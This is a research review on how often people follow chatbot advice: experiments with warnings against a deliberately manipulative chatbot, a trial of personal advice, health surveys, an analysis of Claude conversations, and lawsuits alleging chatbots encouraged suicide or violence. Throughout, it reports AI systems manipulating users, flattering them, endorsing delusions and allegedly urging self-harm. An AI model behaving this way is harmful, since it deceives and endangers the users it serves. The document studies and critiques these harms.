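The researchers had 150 American participants plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with the help of a chatbot. They instructed the chatbot to manipulate participants at ten points, for instance by flattering them, claiming human memories or favouring one brand, and each time the participant then had to make a choice. The compliance rate is the share of these choices in which people went along with the chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned 30 people to each condition.

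| Protection | Went along with the chatbot |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing on manipulation beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise beforehand | 59.3% |
| Warning during the chat, which people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning during the chat, which required a written reply | 63.0% |

The dismissible warning lowered compliance by 18 percentage points (interval roughly 8 to 28). Its effect was clearest when people chose between two hotels. The chatbot promoted the hotel with worse ratings and a higher price, and 50% of people without protection chose it, compared with 13% of those with the warning.

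The other three kinds of protection did not have statistically significant effects. Compliance was about 9 to 12 points lower with each of them, but with 30 people per condition, the trial could easily have missed effects of that size. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had predicted that requiring a written reply would work best. It did less to reduce compliance than the warning people could dismiss, but that difference could be due to chance, so the trial is not good evidence that making people think harder backfires.

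The warning changed what people did without making them report more manipulation. Participants in every condition could flag suspicious messages, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one, and those who saw the warning flagged about as few as those who didn't. Nor did those who saw it say afterwards that the chatbot had been more manipulative. They may have seen no need to flag messages that already carried a warning, but that doesn't explain their answers afterwards.

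It isn't clear how much of the compliance was due to manipulation, because no group used an honest chatbot and many people would have accepted some of the suggestions anyway. The compliance rate also covers only the choices that followed manipulation. If the barking made people suspicious of everything, they may also have turned down good suggestions, which would offset some of the benefit of lower compliance.

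#### A larger trial that measured beliefs

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask an AI for advice on a topic of their choice, such as managing money. The AI secretly tried to push them towards a harmful belief. After its third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, tags marked manipulative replies, and participants could click to see which phrase was manipulative and what hidden aim it might serve.

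Participants rated how true the belief was, from 0 to 100, before and after the chat. Those without warnings moved 15.3 points towards the AI's position, and those with warnings moved 3.3. After adjusting for topic, the difference was 12.1 points, with an interval of 7.9 to 16.3. Smith and colleagues correctly describe this as a 78% reduction, but that is a relative figure and can't be compared with the 18-point fall in compliance in the dog experiment. Compliance there fell by 25% in relative terms, but even the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the compliance rate includes people who would have said yes to an honest chatbot, whereas a shift in belief is measured from what each person thought before.

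The warnings also lowered people's intention to act on the advice by about half a standard deviation. They had a larger effect, 0.84 standard deviations, on whether people thought the AI had good intentions. Nobody observed what the participants did afterwards, but changes in intention usually produce smaller changes in behaviour, so the effect on action would probably be smaller.

As in the petition trials, participants may have responded partly to a hint about what the researchers wanted. The same may be true of the dog experiment, but to act on the hint, its participants had to choose a different hotel rather than just move a slider.

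Even with the warnings on screen, about 40% of people's messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the AI's motives. People who resisted less tended to move further towards the AI's position. This fits Tomaino's idea that people are easier to persuade when they don't argue, but the correlation was modest (0.28) and could also arise because people who already found the AI's position unconvincing had more reason to argue.

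In earlier research, described in the section on human requesters, telling people that they could refuse to hand over their phones did not significantly reduce compliance. That notice told people only about their rights, whereas these warnings gave them a reason to doubt a particular message. However, neither trial lasted much longer than half an hour, and people who use a chatbot every day might soon stop noticing the warnings.

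#### Detecting the manipulation

A warning also requires something to detect the manipulation. Smith and colleagues avoided this problem by having the manipulative AI record which tactic it was using, which a real manipulator would not do. When two researchers tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, they agreed with each other only moderately, and an AI classifier barely agreed with either of them. The result is therefore best read as an estimate of what warnings could achieve with nearly perfect detection.

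The dog had to rely on an AI classifier that made mistakes. People who could dismiss the warnings got an average of about 13 each, including about four when the chatbot had no instruction to manipulate them. Compliance still fell, so imperfect warnings can have an effect, at least over a single session.

Phishing emails seem easier to detect. In Heiding and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. But with so few legitimate emails, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 18%. At that rate, someone who receives 50 legitimate emails a day would get about nine false warnings and would probably start to ignore the warnings.

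Romance-baiting is much harder to detect, because the early conversations are almost entirely friendly. Gressel and colleagues ran three companies' content filters on 250 simulated scam conversations from the trust-building stage. The most sensitive filter flagged 19% of them, and every flag was a mistake, such as classifying an affectionate joke as harassment. The researchers recommend software that follows a whole conversation and checks whether intimacy grows quickly and money then comes up.

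## Whether people act on chatbot advice in their own lives

In the experiments above, researchers set the task, and most of what people did had no consequences once the study ended. Fewer studies have examined whether people act on a chatbot's advice about their own health, work or relationships. In a large UK trial, about three quarters of participants said they had acted on the advice, but so did about 60% of those who had only chatted about a hobby. Surveys about health advice give lower and more varied figures, partly because their questions differ.

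### The UK trial of personal advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 adults who were broadly representative of the UK population. Most of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about it, such as whether they often had trouble sleeping or felt badly treated by their manager. They then spent 20 minutes discussing a problem with GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked participants whether they had followed the advice.

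The chatbot came in eight versions, which combined three settings:

| Setting | Off | On |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A brief instruction to keep the user safe | Give only evidence-based advice, check that it suits the person, refer them to experts |
| Actionability | Any kind of advice, as a good friend might give | Specific steps, such as avoiding coffee before bed |
| Personalisation | No personal information | Access to the person's demographic details and questionnaire answers |

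The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of these versions or to a control condition, in which people talked to GPT-4o about a hobby or interest. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI, and the researchers told them to treat its advice with caution.

In the eight advice conditions, 75.6% of people said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the control group, a difference of 16 percentage points (interval 10 to 22). The paper also reports this as a 27% relative increase. About 5% of participants did not return for the follow-up, and counting them as not having followed the advice would lower the 75.6% to about 72%.

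Of the people who discussed health, 73.0% followed the advice, compared with 70.5% for relationships and 64.8% for careers. Health advice, such as going to bed earlier, is probably easier to follow than career advice, such as getting a promotion. All three rates are below the overall rate of 75.6%, so the analysis by topic and the overall analysis must have counted different people, and the gap between topics is more informative than the rates.

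#### Why the control group's rate was so high

The hobby chatbot wasn't told to give advice, but it still gave about 0.4 pieces per exchange. Someone who talked about photography might have heard about a local club and gone to it. The 16-point difference therefore compares two kinds of AI advice, rather than advice with no advice, and the 59.5% isn't the share of people who would have acted without a chatbot.

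The high control figure also suggests that much of the 75.6% has little to do with personal problems. People may readily try small suggestions on any subject, or say they did. Either way, the 75.6% is weak evidence that chatbots have a special influence over serious decisions.

Neither group shows what people would have done without the advice. A man who spends 20 minutes telling a chatbot that he is unfit has probably already been thinking about exercise. If he takes up running, he can truthfully say that he followed the advice to run, even if he would have started without it. Researchers could borrow the design of the pension experiment described earlier, randomly giving people with the same problem one of two sensible suggestions and then asking everyone whether they had done each of the two things. If 50% of those advised to keep a sleep diary kept one, and 10% of the others did, the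 advice would have raised the share by 40 percentage points.

### Personalisation, severity and stakes

Personalisation was the only one of the three settings with a reliable effect. It raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%, but the interval for the increase runs from 0.2 to 8 percentage points, so the true effect could be trivial. The personalised chatbot didn't give noticeably more advice, so any benefit probably came from advice that suited people better.

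Luettgau and colleagues suggest that the effect could be larger in ordinary use, because commercial chatbots can remember dozens of conversations. In *Tailored to you*, a newer Google DeepMind trial (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots remembered the earlier conversations, some had the person's answers to a long survey, and some had no personal information. How useful people found the AI and how close they felt to it changed mainly because they kept using it, whether or not it was personalised, but their receptiveness to its advice depended on the kind of personalisation. People can be receptive to advice without acting on it, but a single 20-minute chat may still be a poor guide to what regular users do.

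The safety and actionability settings had no reliable effect on whether people followed the advice. Each side of these comparisons had roughly 1,000 people, so the trial could have missed a difference of a few points but probably not a large one. In the pension experiment, Choi and colleagues also found that adding a short rationale to the AI's recommendation did not detectably change how much of it people adopted.

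The researchers could not randomly assign people to have serious problems, so the results on severity are only correlational. People were most likely to follow advice about problems of intermediate severity. Those with trivial problems may have had little reason to act, and those with very severe ones may have found the advice harder to carry out. Even so, 62% of people who rated their problem as very severe said they had followed the advice. That rate is high for chatbot advice, but about the same as the rate among people who had talked about their hobbies.

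To measure the stakes, another AI picked out the most important piece of advice in each conversation and rated how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take. More than 60% of people followed even high-stakes advice. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users did not adjust their reliance on the AI to the potential consequences.

That conclusion is too strong. The estimate suggested that people followed advice less as the stakes rose, and its interval only just included zero. Most of the conversations were also about fairly low-stakes issues. More importantly, the AI rated the stakes of one piece of advice, while participants reported whether they had followed the advice in general. If the chatbot told someone to consider a new career and update her CV, she could have updated only the CV, answered yes, and been counted as following high-stakes advice.

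### Who followed the advice

Religious believers, younger people and more experienced chatbot users were more likely to say they had followed the advice. The odds were about 1.6 times as high for believers as for other people, so if 70% of non-believers said they had followed the advice, about 79% of believers would have. This difference is bigger than the one personalisation made, but its cause is unknown. These groups may have brought problems that were easier to act on, or they may be more inclined to say yes. Gender and education made no detectable difference.

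People who gave higher ratings of their intention to follow the advice right after the chat were much more likely to report later that they had followed it. People were also somewhat more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, perhaps because they had not already tried it.

The trial did not test whether trust in the chatbot predicted following its advice. The closest measure was how safe people thought the advice was, which had no detectable effect on whether they followed it after accounting for their intentions and other ratings. Other evidence suggests that favourable ratings are a weak guide to action. For example, in the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, people trusted AI advisers more than human ones but gave no more to charity after talking to them.

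A chatbot's overall sycophancy, its tendency to tell users what they want to hear, did not predict whether people followed its advice. When the researchers divided sycophancy into five traits, two of them, flattery and seeking the user's approval, were associated with higher rates of following advice. They had not planned this analysis, and users' behavior could have influenced the chatbot's instead. For example, someone who calls a suggestion brilliant and says he'll start tomorrow may attract more flattery, and is also more likely to start.

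### What counts as following advice

Nobody observed whether participants followed the advice. The same researchers who had provided it asked them about it later, so some may have said yes to be agreeable, and others may have misremembered. Suppose that in both groups one in five of those who ignored the advice claimed to have followed it. The true rates would then be about 70% and 49%, and the gap between them would grow from 16 points to about 20. False claims can thus make compliance look too common and the difference between groups look too small. But if people felt more pressure to claim progress on a personal problem than on a hobby, the difference could look too large instead.

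A yes-or-no question also doesn't measure how much of the advice someone followed. Suppose a chatbot makes ten suggestions, and each person has a 13% chance of acting on any one of them. About 75% of people would act on at least one suggestion and could answer yes, even though people ignored 87% of the advice on average. Rates of following advice were slightly higher in conversations with more advice per reply, as this example would predict, but the researchers did not vary the amount of advice at random.

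In the pension experiment, about as many people moved towards the AI's recommendation as said yes in the UK trial, but on average they moved less than halfway. To measure how far people follow advice in daily life, researchers could ask about each suggestion in the transcript separately, and ideally collect evidence such as a booked appointment or a step counter's record.

### Harmful advice

The trial can't show how often people follow harmful advice, because the researchers tried to screen it out. A second AI checked every reply before the participant saw it and made GPT-4o rewrite any it flagged as potentially harmful.

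The researchers reviewed the flagged replies afterwards and judged that potentially harmful advice made up 0.09% of all replies. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants (about 1%) would have seen at least one such reply. At that rate, a million similar conversations would expose nearly 10,000 people to such advice. The safety setting did not detectably reduce how often it appeared.

These figures are probably too low, because the review covered only replies that the filter had caught. The filter was 96% accurate on examples that were clearly safe or clearly harmful, but that test left out the borderline cases. Even the professionals who rated the training examples often disagreed about how harmful the advice was, especially in mental health.

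The experiments with wrong answers described earlier suggest that people often fail to notice bad advice but don't follow all of it. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rarely adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with poor reasons. People may also examine advice about their own marriage more carefully than an answer about film trivia.

### Well-being

Following the advice didn't seem to help people much. Right after the chat, people who had discussed a personal problem had slightly lower well-being than those who had discussed a hobby. The difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Personalised advice did slightly better than unpersonalised advice, but no better than talking about a hobby.

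People who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who said they had not. This was just as true in the hobby group, so it doesn't show that solving personal problems made people happier. People who are ready to make changes may both follow advice and feel better, and those who like to please researchers may report both.

Averages can hide harm to a few people, so the researchers also counted those whose symptoms of depression or anxiety became clearly worse. About 6% to 8% of participants deteriorated in each condition, with no detectable difference between the advice and hobby conversations. The trial can't show how many would have deteriorated without a chatbot, because everyone in it talked to one. Participants also came from the general population and had a single filtered conversation, whereas the most serious reports of harm involve vulnerable people and long use.

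In the pension experiment, the more aggressive recommendation led people to take more risk, but neither recommendation gave them a detectably better return for the risk they took.

### Surveys of people who asked about their health

Surveys can cover people who consulted a chatbot without a researcher asking them to. In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024), Yun and Bickmore asked 297 people in several countries where they had looked for health information in the past year and whether they had followed it.

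| Source | Users who followed its advice | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Health websites | 132 of 203 | 65% |
| Search engines | 184 of 291 | 63% |
| Health forums | 49 of 84 | 58% |
| Health apps | 31 of 54 | 57% |
| Social media | 59 of 119 | 50% |
| Chatbots | 30 of 63 | 48% |
| Voice assistants, such as Siri | 10 of 24 | 42% |

Yun and Bickmore interpret the low rate for chatbots as a sign of caution. But with only 63 chatbot users, the confidence interval runs from about 36% to 60%, so chatbots may not differ from social media or forums. People also rated the sources about equally trustworthy, and only 12 of the 63 chatbot users had checked the information elsewhere, compared with about half of search engine users. If people were wary of chatbots, they would probably check more often.

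A simpler explanation is that people had used search engines more often than chatbots. Someone who looks up 50 symptoms in a year has more chances to follow at least one piece of advice than someone who tries a chatbot twice. The survey covered a whole year and recorded only whether people had followed a source's advice, so it can't show whether they were more likely to follow a given piece of advice from a search engine or just used search engines more. It also dates from 2024, when far fewer people relied on chatbots.

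The 48% is well below the 73% of people in the UK trial who followed health advice, but everyone in the trial had 20 minutes of conversation designed to produce suggestions. A person who asks a chatbot what a blood test measures may get a good answer that contains no advice to follow.

#### Skipping the doctor

Several larger surveys have since covered a more specific act, skipping or postponing medical care because of what an AI said. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 American adults. King's Health Partners (2026) surveyed 2,093 adults in the UK. The other academic surveys are *Generative AI use before medical visits*, which recruited people in Poland through social media; *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from Saudi Arabia; and *Behavioral Dynamics of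 AI Trust and Health Care Delays Among Adults*, with 2,460 respondents. The last row of the table comes from a survey by eHealth, a company that helps Americans find health insurance, as reported in Fierce Pharma's *AI medical advice changes care decisions of most users*.

| Survey | Whom the percentage covers | Skipped or postponed care |
|---|---|---|
| *Behavioral Dynamics* | All respondents, including non-users | 12% |
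| Gallup | People who used AI for health in the past 30 days | 14% |
| King's Health Partners | People who had sought health advice from AI | 21% |
| Saudi Arabia | Survey participants | 22% |
| Poland | People who used AI before a medical visit | 28% |
| eHealth | People who had asked AI for medical advice | 36% |

Much of this variation comes from differences in the group each percentage is based on and the period it covers. In *Behavioral Dynamics*, 285 people had deferred or cancelled care, which is 12% of all 2,460 respondents but 19% of the 1,525 who had ever asked an AI for health advice. Gallup's 14% covers only visits skipped in the previous 30 days, so the share who have ever skipped one is presumably higher.

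The company's figure deserves the least weight. Half of its respondents had asked an AI for medical advice, twice the share in Gallup's nationally representative survey, so the company probably surveyed unusually keen users or defined medical advice more loosely. It also reported that almost two thirds of users had acted on AI advice without consulting a doctor, but this could include minor steps such as drinking more water.

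Large national totals also need checking. Raynes and Maese estimate that 14 million American adults skipped a visit. But they also report that only a quarter of adults, fewer than 70 million people, have ever used AI for health information, and 14% of 70 million is under 10 million.

None of these percentages is a compliance rate, because the surveys did not count how many people the AI had told to stay at home. In the British survey, 20% of those who sought advice said the AI had not encouraged them to see a professional, and 21% had decided against professional care because of something it said. The published figures do not show how much these two groups overlap. If they were mostly the same people, nearly everyone the AI had not encouraged to see a professional stayed away, but otherwise many stayed away even though it had encouraged them to go.

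The best group for measuring compliance would be people who asked a chatbot whether they needed a doctor. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), 29% of chatbot users, or about 15% of American adults, said they used chatbots to help decide this. KFF (2026), a health policy organisation, found a similar 16%. Neither survey asked what the chatbot advised and whether the person followed the advice.

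KFF asked whether people had followed up with a professional. Of those who used AI for physical health, 42% had not, and of those who used it for mental health, 58% had not. These figures are weak evidence about compliance, because some of these people had questions that didn't need a doctor, and others may have ignored the AI's advice to see one.

People may also credit the AI with a decision they would have made anyway. In Gallup's survey, 14% of recent users said they turned to AI because they could not pay for a visit, and in the British survey a quarter did so because the wait for the health service was too long. Many of them would have gone without care whatever the chatbot told them.

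AI advice can also lead people to see a doctor. In the Saudi survey, 25% had sought care because an AI recommended it, slightly more than had postponed a visit because an AI reassured them. Counting only postponed visits would miss this effect.

Trust is as hard to interpret here as in the UK trial. In Gallup's survey, a third of recent users trusted the accuracy of AI health information at least somewhat, including 4% who trusted it strongly, and about a third distrusted it. Raynes and Maese suggest that many people are making decisions without full confidence in the advice, but the 14% who skipped a visit could all have come from the third who trusted it at least somewhat.

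The Polish survey shows most clearly which advice people act on. Of 880 people who had used AI for health, 377 (43%) had changed something about their health without asking a doctor first. Of those 377, most had changed their diet or supplements, and almost half had taken over-the-counter medicine. Fifty-six people, about 6% of all the AI users, had stopped taking a medication, which could do far more harm than changing a diet if the medicine was necessary.

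## Conversation logs, court cases and case reports

The surveys above relied on people's memories of a chatbot's advice. AI companies have records of the conversations themselves, in which users talk for as long as they like without a researcher present. Of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, roughly 1 in 2,000 contained signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and roughly 1 in 5,500 contained signs that the user had acted against their own values. Court cases describe far more serious acts, including suicides, but they don't show how common such acts are, and most of their claims about the chatbot's role are unproven.

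### How researchers classified conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two were affiliated with the University of Toronto. The researchers looked for conversations that could "disempower" users by distorting their beliefs about reality, value judgements or actions. For example, a woman might ask Claude whether her partner is manipulating her. If Claude agrees without question, she may end up with a less accurate view of the relationship. If Claude also drafts an angry message and she sends it unchanged, she may regret it.

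AI models read the conversations, to protect users' privacy. A small model first removed those that were clearly irrelevant, such as requests for help with code, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for distortion in the rest from "none" to "severe". A conversation counted as severe for beliefs if Claude had confirmed a delusion or made up information, and as severe for actions if the user had handed over many decisions in different parts of life. When the potential was at least moderate, Opus 4.5 also looked for signs that the distortion had happened. The table combines rates from the paper and from Anthropic's summary of it.

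| What the conversation could distort | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The severe rates are less certain than the huge sample suggests. Sharma and colleagues found that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale, but this counts a moderate conversation rated as severe as a match. In 100,000 conversations, about 408 had moderate potential to distort beliefs and 77 had severe potential. If the model had wrongly moved 5% of the moderate ones up a level, about 20 of the 77 would be mistakes. The model was also judging conversations with other versions of Claude, and it might miss the same problems they do.

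The overall rates also depend heavily on what people use Claude for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. A companion app that nobody uses for programming could therefore have a much higher overall rate, even if it handled each kind of conversation as Claude does.

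### How they identified people who had acted

The researchers inferred what users had done from what users typed. Some told Claude they had sent a former partner or relative a message it had drafted, then wrote that they regretted it instantly or should have trusted their intuition. Others embraced a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed, and appeared to end relationships or confront the supposed conspirators because of it. Anthropic describes this as reasonable evidence, but not confirmation, that people had acted.

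Neither rate in the last column is a compliance rate. The rate for actions relied largely on expressions of regret, so it would usually exclude someone who sent Claude's message word for word and was happy with the result. The rate for beliefs could include a user who wrote "you've opened my eyes" and then did nothing.

Signs of a distorted belief appeared in about 720 conversations, or 10% of the roughly 7,200 with at least moderate potential to distort beliefs. For actions, the share was about 2%. The true shares are probably higher, because the logs don't show what users do after a conversation ends, such as resigning from a job. Even if a user mentioned the resignation in a later conversation, the researchers could not connect the two because they analysed each conversation separately. Some actions may also have been counted that never happened, since a user can write "I sent it" without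 having sent anything.

A log also has no control group. If a man sends a break-up message that Claude worded, the log can't show whether the relationship would have lasted without it.

The rates are shares of conversations, not people. If each user had 20 conversations a week, and no user had more than one severe conversation about beliefs, about 1 user in 65 would have one each week. If those severe conversations all came from users who had no other kind, only 1 user in 1,300 would have them, but those users would probably be in much more danger.

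#### Who was leading whom

Most of the advice people followed in these conversations was advice they had asked for. They asked Claude what they should do or whether they were in the wrong, and usually accepted the answer. In most cases Claude was not pushing them towards a goal of its own, unlike the AI in the petition trials, which was instructed to persuade.

A few users went further and treated Claude as an authority. They called it "Master", asked permission for routine decisions and wrote that it knew better than they did. Severe cases made up about 1 in 3,900 conversations. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion, signs of actual distortion were more common when users treated Claude this way or were strongly attached to it. But some of this was role-play, and the classifier also flagged conversations in which the user was the master and Claude the servant.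 The study therefore doesn't show how many people would obey a chatbot that gave them a serious order.

The company would not have noticed most of these problems from users' ratings. In a separate sample of over 500,000 rated conversations, users gave above-average approval to those with at least moderate potential for distortion. Approval was below average when people seemed to have acted against their values, but people who had adopted a false belief still rated the conversation favourably. The share of rated conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether Claude had changed, people had become more willing to confide in it, or different people had started leaving ratings.

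### What a judge found in the Chail case

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, entered the private grounds of Windsor Castle armed and told a police officer he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to three offences. In October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years in custody, beginning in a secure psychiatric hospital. The psychiatrists disagreed about his mental state, so the judge had to make detailed findings about what led to the crime (Hilliard, 2023, *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*).

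Chail had created a companion called Sarai on the chatbot app Replika and exchanged more than 5,000 messages with it, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*. He joined on 2 December, so this was an average of over 200 a day. He told Sarai he was an assassin. When he asked whether it thought he was mad, it said no, and when he asked about going after his target earlier than planned, it reassured him. On Christmas Eve it said it would never let him die, but agreed that they would be united in death.

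The chatbot can't have given Chail the idea, because he conceived the plan early in 2021 and bought the weapon in November. It may still have strengthened his resolve. Two of the psychiatrists, including the one instructed by the prosecution, thought it might have encouraged him. Chail told one of them that being with Sarai after death was quite a big motive. Hilliard gave weight to this belief when assessing Chail's state of mind but did not find that the chatbot had caused the crime.

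Chail most clearly did what the chatbot said when he abandoned his plan. Two weeks earlier, Sarai had told him that his purpose was to live. He told the police that he remembered this in the castle grounds and decided to give himself up, and Hilliard accepted this explanation.

Sarai had both reassured Chail about his plan and given him a reason to drop it. A chatbot that tends to go along with its user can easily contradict itself over thousands of messages, so the few quotations that either side in a lawsuit picks from a long log are weak evidence of the chatbot's overall influence.

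### Lawsuits against OpenAI and Google

The claims in the civil cases below are allegations from the plaintiffs' complaints, and the companies dispute that they are to blame.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their son Adam, who died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. He had started using ChatGPT as a study aid about seven months earlier, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes. His parents allege that the chatbot encouraged him to harm himself and gave him instructions. They argue that it was a defective product and that OpenAI failed to warn people of the danger.

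OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied responsibility. It said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times (ThePrint, *In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen's death*). It also argued that he had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms of service (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, 2025). The family's lawyer called this response disturbing.

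Both accounts of the messages could be accurate. If so, Adam ignored the chatbot's referrals many times, and the dispute is about whether he followed its other advice. The company's count shows that the chatbot did more than encourage him, but it doesn't show that the referrals were an adequate safeguard. Someone who has seen the same suggestion 50 times may no longer notice it, especially if the conversation then carries on as before.

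#### The Gavalas complaint

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in October 2025. His father, Joel, sued Google in March 2026. The complaint alleges that Google's chatbot, Gemini, sent Jonathan on a mission to cause a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's airport, as O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press. No attack took place. According to the ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man's death by suicide and 'mass casualty' attempt*, the complaint also alleges that Gemini claimed to be conscious and in love with Jonathan, told him his father was a foreign intelligence asset, and urged him to take his own life after the mission failed.

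Chail brought his own plan to the chatbot, whereas the Gavalas complaint alleges that the chatbot supplied it. If a court finds this true, the case will be much stronger evidence than Chail's that people can follow a chatbot's extreme instructions. It would resemble the hoax police calls described earlier, in which callers needed only a false identity and an urgent story to get people to comply. The claim about Gavalas's father is also similar to how high-control groups limit members' contact with outsiders who might disagree.

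Google replied that Gemini had told Jonathan it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. It added that it designs Gemini not to encourage violence or suggest self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. The referrals are directly relevant to the claim that Gemini urged him to die. The reminders that it was an AI are less relevant, because he allegedly already believed Gemini was a conscious AI.

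#### The state attorneys general

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. The eight states allege that ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They also accuse OpenAI of using flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent.

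Nine states have sued OpenAI, but the eight October suits share lawyers and contain large identical passages, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, so they may not reflect separate investigations. The main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. A court could probably decide that without determining how many users did what ChatGPT told them, so even a victory for the states might reveal little about compliance.

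OpenAI said it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In August the company had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger guardrails and parental controls.

Early rulings in such cases do not always decide whether the allegations are true. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role when a man killed his mother and himself, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The judge was deciding only whether the case could go ahead alongside related ones in state court. Other families' suits were still before a San Francisco court in December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco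 Courtroom*.

### Whether the illness came first

Several of these cases involve delusions, which some people call "AI psychosis" when they emerge during chatbot use. The obvious alternative explanation is that the person was already becoming ill. People who are losing touch with reality may talk to a chatbot for hours because they are isolated and awake at night, and their delusions will then appear throughout the log whether or not the chatbot made them worse.

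Chail's case is unusually informative because three psychiatrists examined him and gave evidence over six days. He had described hearing voices since childhood, when he was sexually abused. Hilliard found that he was psychotic by the time of the crime and that the psychosis could have begun as early as September 2021, over two months before he joined Replika. The chatbot may therefore not have started the illness, but it did shape it, because Chail came to believe that he was talking to an angel through the app. Three other figures he had reported seeing disappeared before he took any antipsychotic medication, but Sarai disappeared only after he had taken it.

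One of the psychiatrists disagreed that Chail had been psychotic. Chail had told him that he never truly believed the figures were real and that he could control them. Chail had also once asked Sarai whether it loved him only because of its programming. Specialists who had interviewed Chail could not agree on whether he was psychotic, so a reader who has only a chat log should be very cautious about diagnosing its author.

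Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions he already had and encouraged him to attempt suicide. ChatGPT could have made his illness worse even though he had it before.

The Claude logs give this idea some support. In the conversations that could distort beliefs, Claude more often endorsed a suspicion the user had raised than invented one. The user then built on it, and the beliefs usually became more elaborate. In severe cases, people who thought they were under surveillance took it as further proof each time Claude agreed. This looks like a feedback loop, though someone with a developing psychosis might have elaborated the same beliefs without talking to Claude.

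Coincidence alone would produce many such cases. Suppose that 1 adult in 5,000 becomes psychotic for the first time each year for reasons unrelated to AI. Among a billion chatbot users, that would be 200,000 people a year, and many of them would discuss their delusions with a chatbot. Researchers could test whether chatbots add to that number by comparing the rate of new illness among heavy users with the rate among similar people who rarely use chatbots, using medical records to establish when symptoms began. Even then, early symptoms might have led people to use chatbots more. A company could avoid that problem by giving a stronger safeguard to a random half of its users and comparing how often each half showed signs of a crisis.

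### Why cases can't give a rate

Dozens of people have brought private suits against OpenAI, but as with the hoax police calls, nobody has counted the people who did not comply. Suppose 50 such cases, against any company, each accurately describe a person who did something dangerous because a chatbot encouraged it. The compliance rate would be 50% if chatbots had encouraged 100 people in this way, but 0.05% if they had encouraged 100,000.

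The 50 would also be an undercount. A family can sue only if it finds the conversations, connects them with what happened and is willing to go to court. Survivors who feel ashamed might never tell anyone. But nobody sues when a chatbot talks someone out of a suicide attempt, so the cases can't show whether chatbots cause more deaths than they prevent.

One proven case is enough to show that something can happen. Chail's case shows that a chatbot can reassure a person who is planning a killing, and that the person may later act on something else it said. In the Gavalas case, nobody has yet proved that a chatbot can talk a user into a violent mission he had not thought of himself.

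Rare outcomes still matter because so many people use these systems. If a chatbot led one user in a million to do something dangerous each year, that would be 1,000 people a year among a billion users. Less serious problems would be far more common. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the rate they found for Claude, about 76,000 of every 100 million daily conversations with a chatbot would have severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. Other chatbots may have higher or lower rates.

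The UK study of personal advice had about 2,300 participants. If nobody in a trial of that size did anything dangerous because of the chatbot, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 770 (the upper end of the 95% confidence interval). At that rate, 1.3 million of a billion users would do something dangerous because of the chatbot.
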